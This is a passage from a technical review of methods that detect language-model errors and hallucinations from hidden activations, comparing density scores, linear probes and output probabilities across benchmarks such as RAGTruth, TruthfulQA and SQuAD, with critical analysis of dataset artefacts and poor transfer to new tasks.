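Postels and colleagues' explanation is that a representation's location contains information about whether the prediction is correct, but also much that is irrelevant to it. A density score doesn't distinguish between the two, and it ignores the predicted class probabilities, which SNGP uses. They don't think scale is the problem, since the networks themselves segmented street scenes well. They advise against relying only on distances or densities when uncertainty has to track accuracy.

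A defender of these methods could reply that most were built for OOD detection, as Postels and colleagues acknowledge. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* uses the density only for epistemic uncertainty and softmax entropy for ambiguous inputs, so testing the density alone leaves out half of the method.

But this test should suit an OOD detector fairly well, because corrupted images are themselves a shift from the training data and networks misclassify them more often. Suppose half the images are clean, with 10% errors, and half are corrupted, with 40% errors. A score that separated the two halves perfectly but carried no other information would rank errors with an AUROC of 0.70. DDU's 0.673 on CIFAR-10 is therefore no evidence that its density helps identify which of two equally corrupted images the network got wrong.

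### Density scores on language-model activations

The same language model produces both right and wrong answers, so the representations of wrong answers need not be unusual. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) compared 46 uncertainty scores on three models with 7 or 13 billion parameters. Their Mahalanobis score averages the hidden representations of all the answer's tokens and measures how far this average lies from the mean of 1,000 training examples. A relative version subtracts the distance to a reference fitted on general web text, which lowers the score of text that is also unusual by that reference.

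The table gives AUROCs for detecting bad answers, averaged over the three models. Sequence probability is the probability the model assigns to its whole answer.

| Task | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis | Sequence probability | Answer length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staying faithful to a source text | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Short factual answers | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Long factual answers | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
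| Recognising that something does not exist | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

Most of the distance scores are below 0.5, so bad answers tended to look more typical than good ones. Answer length may explain part of this. An average over many tokens varies less than an average over a few, so long answers tend to lie closer to the centre. Long answers were also worse in the source-text task. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 27% of the shortest fifth of answers contained a hallucination, compared with 85% of the longest fifth.

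The reference data could also explain the failure. Agnimo and colleagues fitted the distance to each task's training split, and in the short-answer task between 86% and 93% of the test answers they scored were wrong. If a similar share of the training answers were wrong, the distance mostly measured how far an answer lay from typical wrong answers.

A third problem is that 1,000 averaged vectors are too few to determine a covariance matrix over 4,096 activations. One of the other scores averages an answer's percentile rank for distance with its rank for perplexity, which is based on the average log probability per token. On all four tasks, this score's AUROC matched that of perplexity alone to two decimal places. This would happen if all the test answers' distances fell outside the range of the training distances, because every answer would then get the same distance percentile.

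*Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues, 2025) addresses all three problems to some extent. Its method fits the mean and covariance at each layer to the vectors of individual tokens from answers that count as correct, so 1,000 such answers of 50 tokens provide 50,000 vectors, though not independent ones. To score a new answer, it computes each token's distance and averages the distances, rather than averaging the vectors first.

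The prediction rejection ratio measures how well an uncertainty score ranks errors. It tracks the average quality of the remaining answers as the most uncertain ones are removed, scaled so that 0 is random and 1 is a perfect ranking. Distances on averaged vectors had ratios close to or below zero on most of the eleven datasets, while distances on individual tokens did better on nearly all. On TruthfulQA and a set of medical questions, restricting the reference data to correct answers raised the ratio by 0.2 to 0.3.

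The full method also trains a linear regression to predict answer quality from the distances at all layers, compressed to ten principal components, so it is partly a probe. The table gives prediction rejection ratios for Llama 3.1 8B, using the relative distance. CoQA has conversational questions about a passage, SciQ has science questions, and MMLU has multiple-choice exam questions.

| Dataset | Sequence probability | Azaria and Mitchell's probe | Token distances | Distances and sequence probability |
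|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.687 | 0.522 | 0.394 | 0.702 |
| CoQA | 0.450 | 0.082 | 0.324 | 0.419 |
| SciQ | 0.582 | 0.388 | 0.542 | 0.542 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.277 | 0.112 | 0.251 | 0.353 |
| GSM8K | 0.380 | 0.598 | 0.606 | 0.642 |
| MMLU | 0.405 | 0.481 | 0.504 | 0.816 |

Token distances beat the probe on five of these six datasets, but on their own they beat sequence probability only on GSM8K and MMLU. Adding sequence probability to the regression gives a better score than sequence probability alone on four datasets, most clearly on MMLU. The extra computation adds 5% to 8% to the time the model takes to answer, compared with 315% or more for methods that sample several answers.

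The pattern was similar when Vazhentsev and colleagues checked individual claims in longer texts by Mistral 7B. Token distances had an AUROC of 0.647. Claim-conditioned probability, a score computed from the model's output that considers only alternative tokens supporting or contradicting the claim, had an AUROC of 0.716. Combining the two raised the AUROC to as much as 0.750.

Srey and colleagues found a much larger gap between distances and raw activations. Averaged over their datasets and models, a linear probe on token-level distances from all layers had an AUROC of 0.648, compared with 0.828 for the same kind of probe on the mean hidden representation. Adding an output probability to the distances raised the AUROC only to 0.660. They used the plain distance instead of the relative one, which may have lowered the AUROC, but probably not by enough to explain the whole gap.

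Distances fail partly because they reduce thousands of activations to one number per layer. Suppose the vectors of correct answers have 4,096 independent activations with variance 1, and a wrong answer shifts one activation by three standard deviations. The squared distance of a correct answer averages 4,096, with a standard deviation of about 91. The shift raises that average by only 9, so the distance detects wrong answers with an AUROC of about 0.53. A probe that had learned to use the shifted activation would reach 0.98.

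## Training a probe, and what it adds to the model's output

Unlike a distance score, a probe can learn from labelled answers which deviations go with wrong answers. Its AUROC depends on how flexible the probe is, how many labels it gets and how accurate they are. Even a good probe may add little in practice, because the model's output also contains information about errors and is usually easier to obtain.

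### Linear and more flexible probes

Srey and colleagues compared a linear probe, a neural network with one hidden layer and a convolutional network, using features from Qwen3-8B. The two flexible probes did better than the linear one when the features were weak, such as a single number summarising the output scores. They added little when the input was a hidden representation or a set of attention features. On questions from a different dataset they generally did worse, perhaps because they had learned patterns specific to the training data.

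A linear probe whose input is a single number can only apply a threshold to it. If errors are common at both very high and very low values, no threshold separates them from correct answers, but a network with a hidden layer can. With thousands of activations as input, a linear probe can use many other directions to separate them, so a curved boundary is less necessary.

A linear probe is a sensible default, but a more flexible probe sometimes predicts better. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, a small neural network predicted GPT-OSS-20B's success clearly better than a linear probe did. A more flexible probe is worth using only if it beats the linear one on held-out data.

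### How many labels a probe needs

In Srey and colleagues' tests, AUROC rose as they added labelled answers, but only modestly beyond about 128 to 256 labels, even though a linear probe on 4,096 activations has far more weights than labels at that point.

A simple model shows when so few labels can be enough. Suppose that all activations are independent with variance 1, and that the average vectors of right and wrong answers lie two standard deviations apart. A probe that used exactly the right direction would have an AUROC of 0.92. If a probe instead estimates the direction by subtracting one average from the other, it also picks up noise from every activation. With $d$ activations and $n$ labelled answers of each kind, the separation falls from 2 to about

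$$\frac{4}{\sqrt{4+2d/n}}.$$

With 100 activations, the AUROC would be 0.76 for 32 labels, 0.86 for 128, 0.89 for 256 and 0.91 for 1,024, so most of the improvement comes between 32 and 128 labels. With 4,096 independent activations, it would be only 0.63 for 256 labels. Small labelled sets probably work because real activations are strongly correlated and vary mostly in far fewer than 4,096 directions.

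The number of wrong answers matters more than the total number of labelled answers. If a model is right 95% of the time, only about 13 of 256 labelled answers are wrong. In the example with 100 activations, having so few wrong answers would lower the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.79.

### Where the labels come from

Labelling free-form answers by hand is expensive, so researchers usually automate it. Srey and colleagues compared three labelling methods on questions from TriviaQA, SciQ and PopQA (which includes many obscure subjects). ROUGE measures how many words an answer shares with the reference answer. AlignScore uses a trained model to score how well two texts agree. The third method uses a language model, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, to judge whether the answer is correct. Probes trained on the judge's labels consistently had the highest AUROC.

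Word overlap can mark wrong answers as correct and correct answers as wrong. "Sydney, not Canberra" contains the reference answer "Canberra", while "WWII" shares no words with "Second World War". A judge model can usually handle both cases, but the judge was also Srey and colleagues' standard source of correctness labels. If they also used its labels to test the probes, part of the probes' advantage may come from learning to reproduce the judge's mistakes.

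Mistakes in the test labels also make a good probe look worse. Suppose right and wrong answers are equally common, and a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels are wrong at random. A probe with a true AUROC of $A$ then has a measured AUROC of

$$A(1-2\varepsilon)+\varepsilon.$$

If 10% of the labels are wrong, a probe with a true AUROC of 0.90 has a measured AUROC of 0.82. Two papers' results could differ by this much solely because they labelled the answers differently.

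### The mean shift

To examine what a linear probe uses, Lee, Seo and Lim subtracted the average vector of the right answers from that of the wrong answers and called the difference, $\delta$, the mean shift. They then fitted classifiers with and without this direction. The table gives AUROCs averaged over three models and three datasets.

| What the classifier uses | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Only the mean-shift direction | 0.834 |
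| The mean shift and four other directions | 0.891 |
| All directions, with shrinkage linear discriminant analysis | 0.920 |
| All directions, with unregularised logistic regression | 0.928 |
| All directions, with regularised logistic regression | 0.952 |
| All directions except the mean shift | 0.499 |

Removing one direction out of about 4,000 reduces detection to guessing. Lee, Seo and Lim conclude that the mean shift is necessary for detection, but this result is nearly guaranteed for a linear probe. Removing $\delta$ gives both groups the same average vector, so every weighted sum of the remaining activations has the same average in both groups. If these sums are spread roughly symmetrically around that average, no linear probe can do much better than 0.5. The groups could still differ in variance or other ways that a non-linear probe might detect.

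The other directions do help as long as the mean shift is present. Linear discriminant analysis uses them by weighting the activations with

$$w=\Sigma^{-1}\delta,$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance within each group. Take two activations with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and suppose that wrong answers raise only the first, by 1. The first activation alone gives an AUROC of 0.76. The second contains no information about errors by itself, but it reveals most of the noise in the first. Subtracting 0.9 times the second from the first raises the AUROC to 0.95. Removing the first activation leaves only noise and an AUROC of 0.5.

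A probe that uses only the mean shift misses a lot, and much of the gap comes from correlated noise. A linear probe can also cancel this noise if it estimates the correlations well. The gap can look like evidence that the signal has a complicated shape, which may explain why complex probes seemed to help. Shrinkage linear discriminant analysis, a linear probe that cancels the noise using a stabilised covariance matrix, closes about 73% of the gap between 0.834 and 0.952. Regularised logistic regression, which penalises large weights, matched or beat all twelve alternatives that Lee, Seo and Lim designed for comparison. Regularisation alone added 0.024.

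The mean shift accounts for less than 3% of the total variance, so a method that keeps only the directions of greatest variance can easily lose it. The signal also isn't confined to a few activations. A probe on 200 selected activations kept 98.3% of the full AUROC, but only four of the top 20 activations were the same across all the training splits.

The 0.952 comes from controlled pairs of supplied right and wrong answers, and Lee, Seo and Lim limit their conclusions to this setting. They found that answer length alone gave AUROCs of only 0.51 to 0.61, but right and wrong answers written for a dataset can also differ in wording. Such differences may partly explain why their direction failed on a model's own answers. They note that neural networks beat linear probes in other work on detecting false tokens in free-form text.

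### Evidence that outputs leave out information

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, make the most detailed case that a model's hidden representations contain more factual knowledge than its output shows. They measure knowledge of a fact by how well a score ranks right answers to a question above wrong ones:

$$K=\frac{\text{pairs in which the right answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs of a right and a wrong answer}}.$$

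$K$ is an AUROC computed separately for each question. If a question has two right answers and three wrong ones, there are six pairs of a right and a wrong answer, and ranking five of them correctly gives $K=0.83$. Both answers in a pair belong to the same question, so a probe can't raise $K$ just by recognising which questions are hard.

They asked Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B about 1,700 questions on people's spouses, product manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers, had a judge model label them, and added the reference answer if the model had never produced it. The internal score came from a linear probe on the hidden representation of the question and answer together. They compared this score with three based on output probabilities: the probability of the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and the probability of the word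 "True" when they asked the model whether the answer was correct.

The internal score gave a higher $K$ than any of the three output scores in every model. The average relative increase was 40%, which would raise a $K$ of 0.60 to 0.84. The gap was 57% in Gemma but only 14% in Llama. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Choosing the sampled answer with the highest probe score improved accuracy by 12% in relative terms over the model's most likely answer.

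Part of this gap may come from training. The probe was trained on labelled answers to questions about the same four relations, while the output scores were not trained. Gekhman and colleagues define hidden knowledge as an internal score that beats every possible output score, and a comparison with three untrained scores can't establish that. Comparing the probe with a classifier trained on those three scores and the text of the answer would be a stronger test. The probe may also have benefited if the reference answers, which came from a database, were worded differently from the model's own.

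*Revealing economic facts* (2025) reports a similar result for numbers. A linear model trained on hidden representations, with only a few dozen labelled samples, often estimated economic statistics more accurately than the language model's written answers did, especially for less common statistics. This held for language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers also beat the written answers without any labels for the target statistic, by learning from other statistics. But a single written number is a weak baseline, because it leaves out the probabilities of all the numbers the model could have written.

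In a third paper, *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) argued that hidden representations contain more information about correctness than the output uses. They found a mean-shift direction from fifty labelled examples, used it to choose between multiple-choice answers, and compared the results with the model's token probabilities. The current version, titled *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, reverses that position. Its abstract gives no reason for the change, and the original results no longer count as evidence for hidden knowledge. The original comparison also shared a weakness with *Inside-Out*, because the direction came from labelled examples while the token probabilities were used without any training on them.

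### Adding a probe to a strong output baseline

A more direct test is to train the best possible detector on the output, then see how much it improves when it also gets the hidden representations. If $S$ is the output information and $H$ the hidden representation, the added value is

$$\Delta_H=\text{AUROC}(S+H)-\text{AUROC}(S).$$

The result depends on what $S$ includes. The full set of next-token scores normally determines the last layer's vector, because a vocabulary has many more tokens than the vector has activations. Most output baselines reduce those scores to a few numbers, such as an average probability, so a probe can look better simply because the baseline leaves out so much of the information in the scores.

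*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) presents a broad baseline for two cybersecurity tasks. In the first, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B had to recall the catalogue codes of attack techniques or software weaknesses from their descriptions. A response counted as wrong if it contained a code that does not exist. The second task used multiple-choice questions.

The baseline combined five kinds of information:

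- the codes or option the model chose
- the length and format of the response or options
- the text of the response or chosen option
- token probabilities and agreement between repeated samples
- the prompt.

A logistic regression scored each kind, and another combined the five scores. To measure what a probe adds, Li, Ma and Wang gave the second regression a sixth score from a probe at 70% of the model's depth. The baseline includes only the text of the chosen option, except in the last row of the table, which adds Llama's full response.

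| Task and model | Output only | Probe only | Both | Added value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalogue codes, Qwen | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 |
| Catalogue codes, Llama | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen | 0.8198 | 0.8292 | 0.8487 | 0.0289 |
| Multiple choice, Llama | 0.7465 | 0.7916 | 0.8061 | 0.0596 |
| Multiple choice, Llama, full response | 0.7689 | 0.7916 | 0.8075 | 0.0387 |

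The probe added far less to the model's output on catalogue codes than on multiple choice, even though its AUROC was much higher on catalogue codes. All the gains are statistically distinguishable from zero, but those on catalogue codes are too small to matter for most purposes.

Much of the contrast between the tasks arises because the baseline left little to improve on catalogue codes. Qwen's baseline AUROC on codes was only 0.011 below a perfect score. The probe closed 14% of the gap to a perfect score for both Qwen and Llama on codes. On multiple choice, it closed 16% for Qwen and, with the full response included, 17% for Llama. By this measure, the probe was about equally useful on both tasks.

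The catalogue baseline may also be unrealistically strong. For Qwen, the codes alone gave an AUROC of 0.983. The same code could appear in both training and test responses, so a text classifier could memorise which codes were fake. Memorising wouldn't help with fake codes it had never seen, and Li and colleagues say they can't tell from their data how well the methods would work on those.

A larger added value doesn't necessarily mean a better detector. When Li and colleagues removed token probabilities and sampling agreement from the baseline, the probe's added value increased, but only because the baseline got worse, and the combined detector did worse too. On multiple-choice questions, the probe alone beat the broad baseline in both models without needing repeated samples. It could therefore replace methods that take more compute, even where it adds little to them.

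The type of probe mattered here too. On Qwen's multiple-choice answers, replacing logistic regression with a neural network reduced the added value from 0.029 to 0.005.

### What the question already reveals

A probe can also predict errors from the kind of question. If a model's training data ends before 2025, for example, its answer to a question that mentions 2025 is likely to be wrong. A probe can detect the year in the hidden representation, but a program given only the text of the question could detect it too.

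*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) tested for this with ConfabQA, a set of 784 questions about well-known facts, obscure facts and events after the models' training data ended. Qwen3-1.7B correctly answered 47% of the questions about facts from before that date and 19% of those about later events. Kazei trained probes on the last prompt token and compared the accuracy of the best layer's probe with that of the best of four classifiers that had no access to the activations. The classifiers used the question's words, simple features such as its length and year, its topic, and its expected difficulty.

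For Qwen3-1.7B, the probe's accuracy was 2.4 percentage points higher overall, 3.0 points higher on questions about earlier facts, and 2.5 points lower on questions about obscure facts. Accuracy varied by 3 to 6 points between test folds, so none of these differences is convincing. Choosing the best of 29 layers also favours the probe slightly.

This result does not hold for all small models. On samples with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the probe's advantage over the question-only classifiers was much larger in Llama 3.2 3B than in either Qwen model.

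| Model | PopQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4.4 points | 9.6 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 5.8 points | not tested |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 24.9 points | 21.3 points |

Llama refused to answer 63% of the PopQA questions, compared with 2% for Qwen3-1.7B, and refusals counted as wrong. The probe could therefore have been detecting upcoming refusals. But when Kazei left out the refusals, Llama's advantage was still 20.8 points on PopQA and 17.7 on TriviaQA.

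Model size doesn't explain the difference either, since Qwen3-4B is larger than Llama 3.2 3B. Kazei suggests the difference comes from a stage of Llama 3's training that teaches the model to refuse questions it would otherwise answer confidently but incorrectly. This is plausible, but the model families differ in many other ways. The probe is also compared only with predictions made from the question alone, so its large advantage on Llama doesn't show how much it would add to token probabilities.

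Hidden representations in the other two models predicted refusals better than they predicted correctness. On ConfabQA, the probe beat the question-only classifiers at distinguishing refusals from wrong answers by 7.4 points in Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 in Gemma 2 2B. A refusal depends only on what the model does next, whereas correctness also depends on facts outside the model.

### Probes on another model's activations

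If a probe mostly detects hard questions, one trained on a different model's activations should work about as well. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Masked by Consensus* with Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each model, they trained probes on the last token of the question to predict whether that model would answer correctly. A self-probe read the model's own activations. Each of the other probes read activations from one of the other two models or from an embedding model, which turns text into vectors for uses such as search.

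The table gives the self-probe's AUROC minus that of the best other probe, averaged over layers. Each range covers three sets of factual questions or two sets of mathematics problems.

| Model | Factual, all questions | Factual, disagreements | Mathematics, all questions | Mathematics, disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.017 to 0.021 | 0.023 to 0.034 | −0.025 to −0.006 | −0.035 to −0.010 |
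| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.012 to 0.002 | 0.018 to 0.032 | −0.014 to −0.005 | −0.011 to 0.012 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.010 to −0.005 | 0.015 to 0.016 | −0.011 to 0.000 | −0.060 to −0.004 |

On the full test sets, only Gemma's self-probe had an advantage, and only on factual questions. Gemma's activations were usually also the best predictors of the other models' factual errors, so they may simply represent questions better.

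Ashuach and colleagues argue that the full test sets hide a real difference. Any two of the models were both right or both wrong on 72% to 83% of questions. If two models agree in this way 80% of the time, knowing whether one is right predicts whether the other is right with 80% accuracy. A probe on one model can therefore predict another model's correctness well by detecting whether the first model is likely to be right.

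To remove this shortcut, they tested the same probes, without retraining, only on questions that one model answered correctly and the other did not. On factual questions, the self-probe then had a statistically significant advantage in all nine combinations of model and dataset. This advantage was close to zero in early layers and grew with depth, which suggests that it depends on what each model recalls. On mathematics problems there was still no consistent advantage, possibly because the difficulty comes more from the problem itself than from which facts a model has learned.

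The self-probe's advantage on factual questions is small, though it was larger at the best layer, up to 0.08. The probes also performed poorly on these questions. Ashuach and colleagues report how much of the remaining gap to a perfect AUROC the self-probe closed. Combined with the differences in the table, this implies that the self-probe's average AUROC was only about 0.50 to 0.57.

Testing only on disagreements also handicaps the other model's probe, because anything it learned about that model's success now predicts the wrong outcome. A self-probe could therefore do better without detecting anything specific to its own model. Even then, at least one of the two models' activations would have to contain information specific to its own answers. The mathematics results also show that testing only on disagreements doesn't automatically give the self-probe an advantage.

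These findings suggest that a model's activations contain some private information about factual errors, but most of a probe's performance on ordinary question sets doesn't depend on it. When Ashuach and colleagues reduced each question to its names and nouns, probes kept a substantial part of their performance on factual questions, so much of the signal seems to reflect how familiar the subject is.

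### Recall and truth

Familiarity is a poor guide to accuracy when a model has learned something false. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) divides hallucinations into two kinds. Unassociated hallucinations have no basis in what the model learned, as when it makes up a birth date for someone it knows nothing about. Associated hallucinations come from strong but misleading connections in the training data. For example, a model might name Sydney as Australia's capital because texts often mention Sydney and Australia together.

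Cheang and colleagues found that unassociated hallucinations form distinct clusters in the hidden representations, so standard methods can detect them reliably. The same methods were ineffective for associated hallucinations, whose representations largely overlap with those of correct answers. The researchers conclude that hidden representations mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something it learned, rather than whether the answer is true.

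This would explain why a probe can do well on ordinary trivia, where many errors are guesses, but miss confident misconceptions. Token probabilities are unlikely to help detect those either, since a strong association also gives the wrong answer a high probability.

Kazei's experiments on Qwen3-1.7B fit this account. Kazei searched 32,768 features extracted from the model's activations and found several that marked refusals but none that marked wrong answers in general. The features most typical of wrong answers reflected topic, phrasing and formatting. Kazei also added the correctness probe's direction to the activations and, separately, subtracted it. Both changes had similar effects, and there was no sign that either made the model more accurate.

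Lee, Seo and Lim's probes had AUROCs of about 0.94 on TruthfulQA's questions about misconceptions, which seems to contradict Cheang and colleagues. But the probes were trained on other answers supplied in the same dataset, so they could have learned how its right and wrong answers differ in wording. Hussain and Kantarcioglu's probes averaged only about 0.71 on TruthfulQA, though with different models and a different procedure. Testing probes on misconceptions that models produce themselves, with a text-only classifier for comparison, would help settle the question.

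## Transfer to new tasks and datasets

A probe learns whatever features separate right from wrong answers in its training data. Some of these features may be specific to the dataset, such as prompt format or answer wording, and stop helping on questions from other datasets. A good AUROC on a benchmark's test set can hide this problem, because the test set normally has the same peculiarities as the training set.

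### A probe that recognises the task

RAGTruth, a widely used benchmark for hallucination detection, contains 17,790 responses that people have checked for hallucinations. The responses come from six language models and three tasks: answering questions from retrieved passages, summarising news articles, and describing a business from data in JSON, a structured text format. The business descriptions contain hallucinations far more often than the other responses. For Llama 2 7B, 86% of them do, compared with 52% of the answers and 46% of the summaries.

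A detector can score well on RAGTruth without detecting errors. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) tested a rule that flags every business description as hallucinated and nothing else. On Llama 2 7B's responses, the rule had an AUROC of 0.712, while the published scores of detectors that use the model's internals ranged from 0.704 to 0.746. On Llama 2 13B's responses, the rule scored 0.809 and the detectors scored 0.803 to 0.824.

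In the test set for the smaller model, about 82% of the descriptions, 35% of the answers and 34% of the summaries contain a hallucination. With 150 responses per task, that makes 226 hallucinated responses, of which 123 (54%) are descriptions, and 224 clean ones, of which 27 (12%) are descriptions. For a yes-or-no rule, the AUROC depends only on these two shares:

$$\frac{1+0.544-0.121}{2}=0.712.$$

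A detector's AUROC depends on how it ranks each hallucinated response against each clean one. Only 27% of these pairs come from the same task, so a detector that recognises the task has an advantage on the other 73%.

The task is easy to recognise from hidden representations. A logistic regression on the last layer's vector at the last token identified the JSON task with an AUROC of 1.0. This doesn't prove that any particular detector uses task identity as a shortcut, but scoring each task separately removes that shortcut. The table gives the results for Llama 2 7B. The ReDeEP detector combines the model's attention to the source text with a measure of how much the model's feedforward layers change the prediction.

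| Method | Answers | Descriptions | Summaries | All tasks together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag every description | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.712 |
| ReDeEP | 0.636 | 0.395 | 0.577 | 0.732 |
| Logistic regression | 0.690 | 0.656 | 0.638 | 0.795 |

ReDeEP ranks the descriptions the wrong way round, although its overall score looks respectable. Logistic regression does better than guessing on every task, so the activations contain some information about errors, but much less than logistic regression's overall AUROC suggests.

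### From RAGTruth to SQuAD

Dubanowska and colleagues then applied detectors developed on RAGTruth to Llama 2 7B's answers to SQuAD questions. Logistic regression scored 0.514, ReDeEP 0.516 and Azaria and Mitchell's probe 0.552. A logistic regression trained on SQuAD itself scored 0.686, so the activations contained a usable signal that the one trained on RAGTruth did not detect. Logistic regression trained on SQuAD and tested on RAGTruth scored 0.448.

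The paper concludes that all the methods perform close to random on new data, but its figures for logistic regression may exaggerate the failure. In several tests, the AUROC for logistic regression equals its average recall over the two classes to four digits, which suggests that the researchers computed it from yes-or-no predictions instead of the probe's probabilities. If every probability rises on a new dataset and passes the threshold, an AUROC computed this way is 0.5 even when the ranking is still perfect. Another probe flagged every RAGTruth response and had an AUROC of exactly 0.500. Azaria and Mitchell's probe also flagged every SQuAD answer, but its AUROC of 0.552 must come from continuous scores and is still poor.

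The two datasets also define a hallucination differently. In RAGTruth, people marked unsupported statements in fairly long responses, while for SQuAD a judge model compared short answers with a reference. A probe may therefore learn to detect unsupported details in a description without getting better at detecting wrong answers in SQuAD.

### Answers supplied by the benchmark

Four of the six benchmarks that Hussain and Kantarcioglu examined put answer text into the prompt, which creates a different artefact. Comparing word frequencies between the wrong answer and the reference, without access to the model, gave an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval (general questions), 0.89 on legal questions, 0.71 on medical questions and 0.69 on TruthfulQA. Their probe, DRIFT, which uses differences between layers, scored 0.96 on HaluEval, but only 0.62 when Llama-3.3-70B wrote its own answers.

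That drop is stronger evidence of an artefact than the word comparison is. The word comparison uses the reference answer, which almost gives it the label, and Azaria and Mitchell's probe scored only 0.54 on HaluEval despite the supplied answers. Part of DRIFT's drop may have another cause, since a model's own errors can be harder to detect than errors written for a dataset.

DRIFT transferred badly. Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained it on each of the six benchmarks and tested it on the other five, and the AUROC averaged 0.504 over the 30 combinations. The best was 0.725, from HaluEval to HaluBench. By their own classification, HaluEval supplies its answers and HaluBench doesn't, yet they present this as transfer between benchmarks of the same kind. In this experiment DRIFT scored only 0.640 on HaluEval itself, compared with 0.96 in their main results, so the probes were weak even before transfer.

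Their results on RAGTruth are inconsistent too. The text gives a range of 0.43 to 0.57 for all methods, but the results table lists 0.78 for a probe that measures how activations vary across ten sampled answers. Most other methods scored near chance, below the 0.64 to 0.69 that logistic regression reached on individual tasks with Llama 2 7B. One possible reason is that RAGTruth's labels describe responses from six earlier models, not from Llama-3.3-70B.

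Levinstein and Herrmann (2024), whose negation tests Dubanowska and colleagues describe, gave an early warning about artefacts. Azaria and Mitchell had trained their probe on true and false statements, but Levinstein and Herrmann argued that it might have learned a property other than truth, such as being true and containing no negation. "Paris is the capital of France" and "Paris is not the capital of France" both link two things that often appear together, but only the first is true. Training data without negations can't separate truth from this kind of association. When the test included negated statements, the probe's accuracy fell to chance.

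Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, built more realistic true and false statements, some from models' own answers to questions. Using two open models, they confirmed some of the earlier findings but found that generalising to text the models wrote remained difficult.

### How far probes transfer

How well a probe transfers depends heavily on how similar the two tasks are. Orgad and colleagues found that their probes generalised between tasks that need similar skills, such as recalling facts, but not between tasks that need different ones. When the skills differed, the probes had no advantage over scores computed from the model's logits. Those scores need no training, so a transferred probe that beats chance is still not worth using unless it also beats them.

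Ha and Vo (2025) report a similar pattern in *Toward Better Generalisation in Uncertainty Estimators*. They trained random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, on the last answer token's vector at a fixed middle layer. The table gives AUROCs for Mistral-7B on trivia, SQuAD (reading comprehension) and Winogrande (choosing which of two words fits a sentence). For the last column, the forests also used four simple features computed from the output tokens' probabilities.

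| Trained on | Tested on | Hidden representation | With output features |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | SQuAD | 0.787 | 0.826 |
| SQuAD | TriviaQA | 0.718 | 0.780 |
| TriviaQA | Winogrande | 0.583 | 0.641 |
| SQuAD | Winogrande | 0.623 | 0.640 |
| Winogrande | TriviaQA | 0.592 | 0.609 |
| Winogrande | SQuAD | 0.649 | 0.681 |

The hidden-representation probes scored between 0.820 and 0.855 when trained and tested on the same dataset. On SQuAD, the probe trained on trivia scored only about 0.04 lower than a probe trained on SQuAD itself. Scores fell much more in every transfer to or from Winogrande. With Llama 2 7B, the probe trained on trivia scored 0.733 on SQuAD, far above the 0.514 that Dubanowska and colleagues got when training on RAGTruth. The two studies used different classifiers and labels, but probes can clearly transfer to SQuAD from a suitable training dataset.

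A probe can also remain useful for ranking answers on a new dataset when its old threshold no longer works well. A Mistral-7B probe trained on MMLU's exam questions had an AUROC of 0.731 on RACE, a reading test, but its accuracy at the usual threshold of 0.5 was only 0.587. A few labelled answers from the new dataset could correct the threshold without retraining the probe.

Srey and colleagues sorted seven datasets into three tasks: short factual answers, yes-or-no questions and multiple choice. They then tested how well linear probes on Qwen3-8B transferred to another dataset from the same task and to a different task.

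| Probe input | New dataset, same task | Different task | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention to the prompt relative to the answer | 0.821 | 0.547 | 0.274 |
| Mean hidden representation | 0.797 | 0.640 | 0.157 |
| Last token, last layer | 0.792 | 0.603 | 0.189 |
| Internal variance | 0.760 | 0.746 | 0.015 |
| Ten highest token probabilities | 0.639 | 0.588 | 0.052 |
| Token-level distances | 0.561 | 0.458 | 0.103 |

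The attention feature is the best of these within a task but nearly useless across tasks. This may be because the balance of attention depends on the lengths of the prompt and the answer, which vary with question format.

Internal variance hardly loses anything. It consists of just three numbers: the entropy of the output and two measures of how much the hidden representation differs between layers. One of these measures scales each layer's vector $h_l$ to length 1, averages the results over all $M$ layers and subtracts the length of the average from 1:

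$$1-\Bigl\lVert \frac{1}{M}\sum_{l}\frac{h_l}{\lVert h_l\rVert}\Bigr\rVert.$$

The result is 0 if the vectors from two layers point in the same direction and 0.29 if they are at right angles. A probe with three such numbers as input can learn little about a dataset's vocabulary or format.

Compression alone doesn't guarantee good transfer. Token-level distances also reduce each layer to one number, but their scores fell below 0.5. Single-number features are also weak because the probe learns only whether high values mean right or wrong. Srey and colleagues found cases where probes from different training sets ranked the same test answers in nearly opposite orders. They ran these transfer tests only once. With Gemma-3-12B, the order of the features changed substantially, although raw activations again lost much of their advantage.

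### Different directions for different tasks

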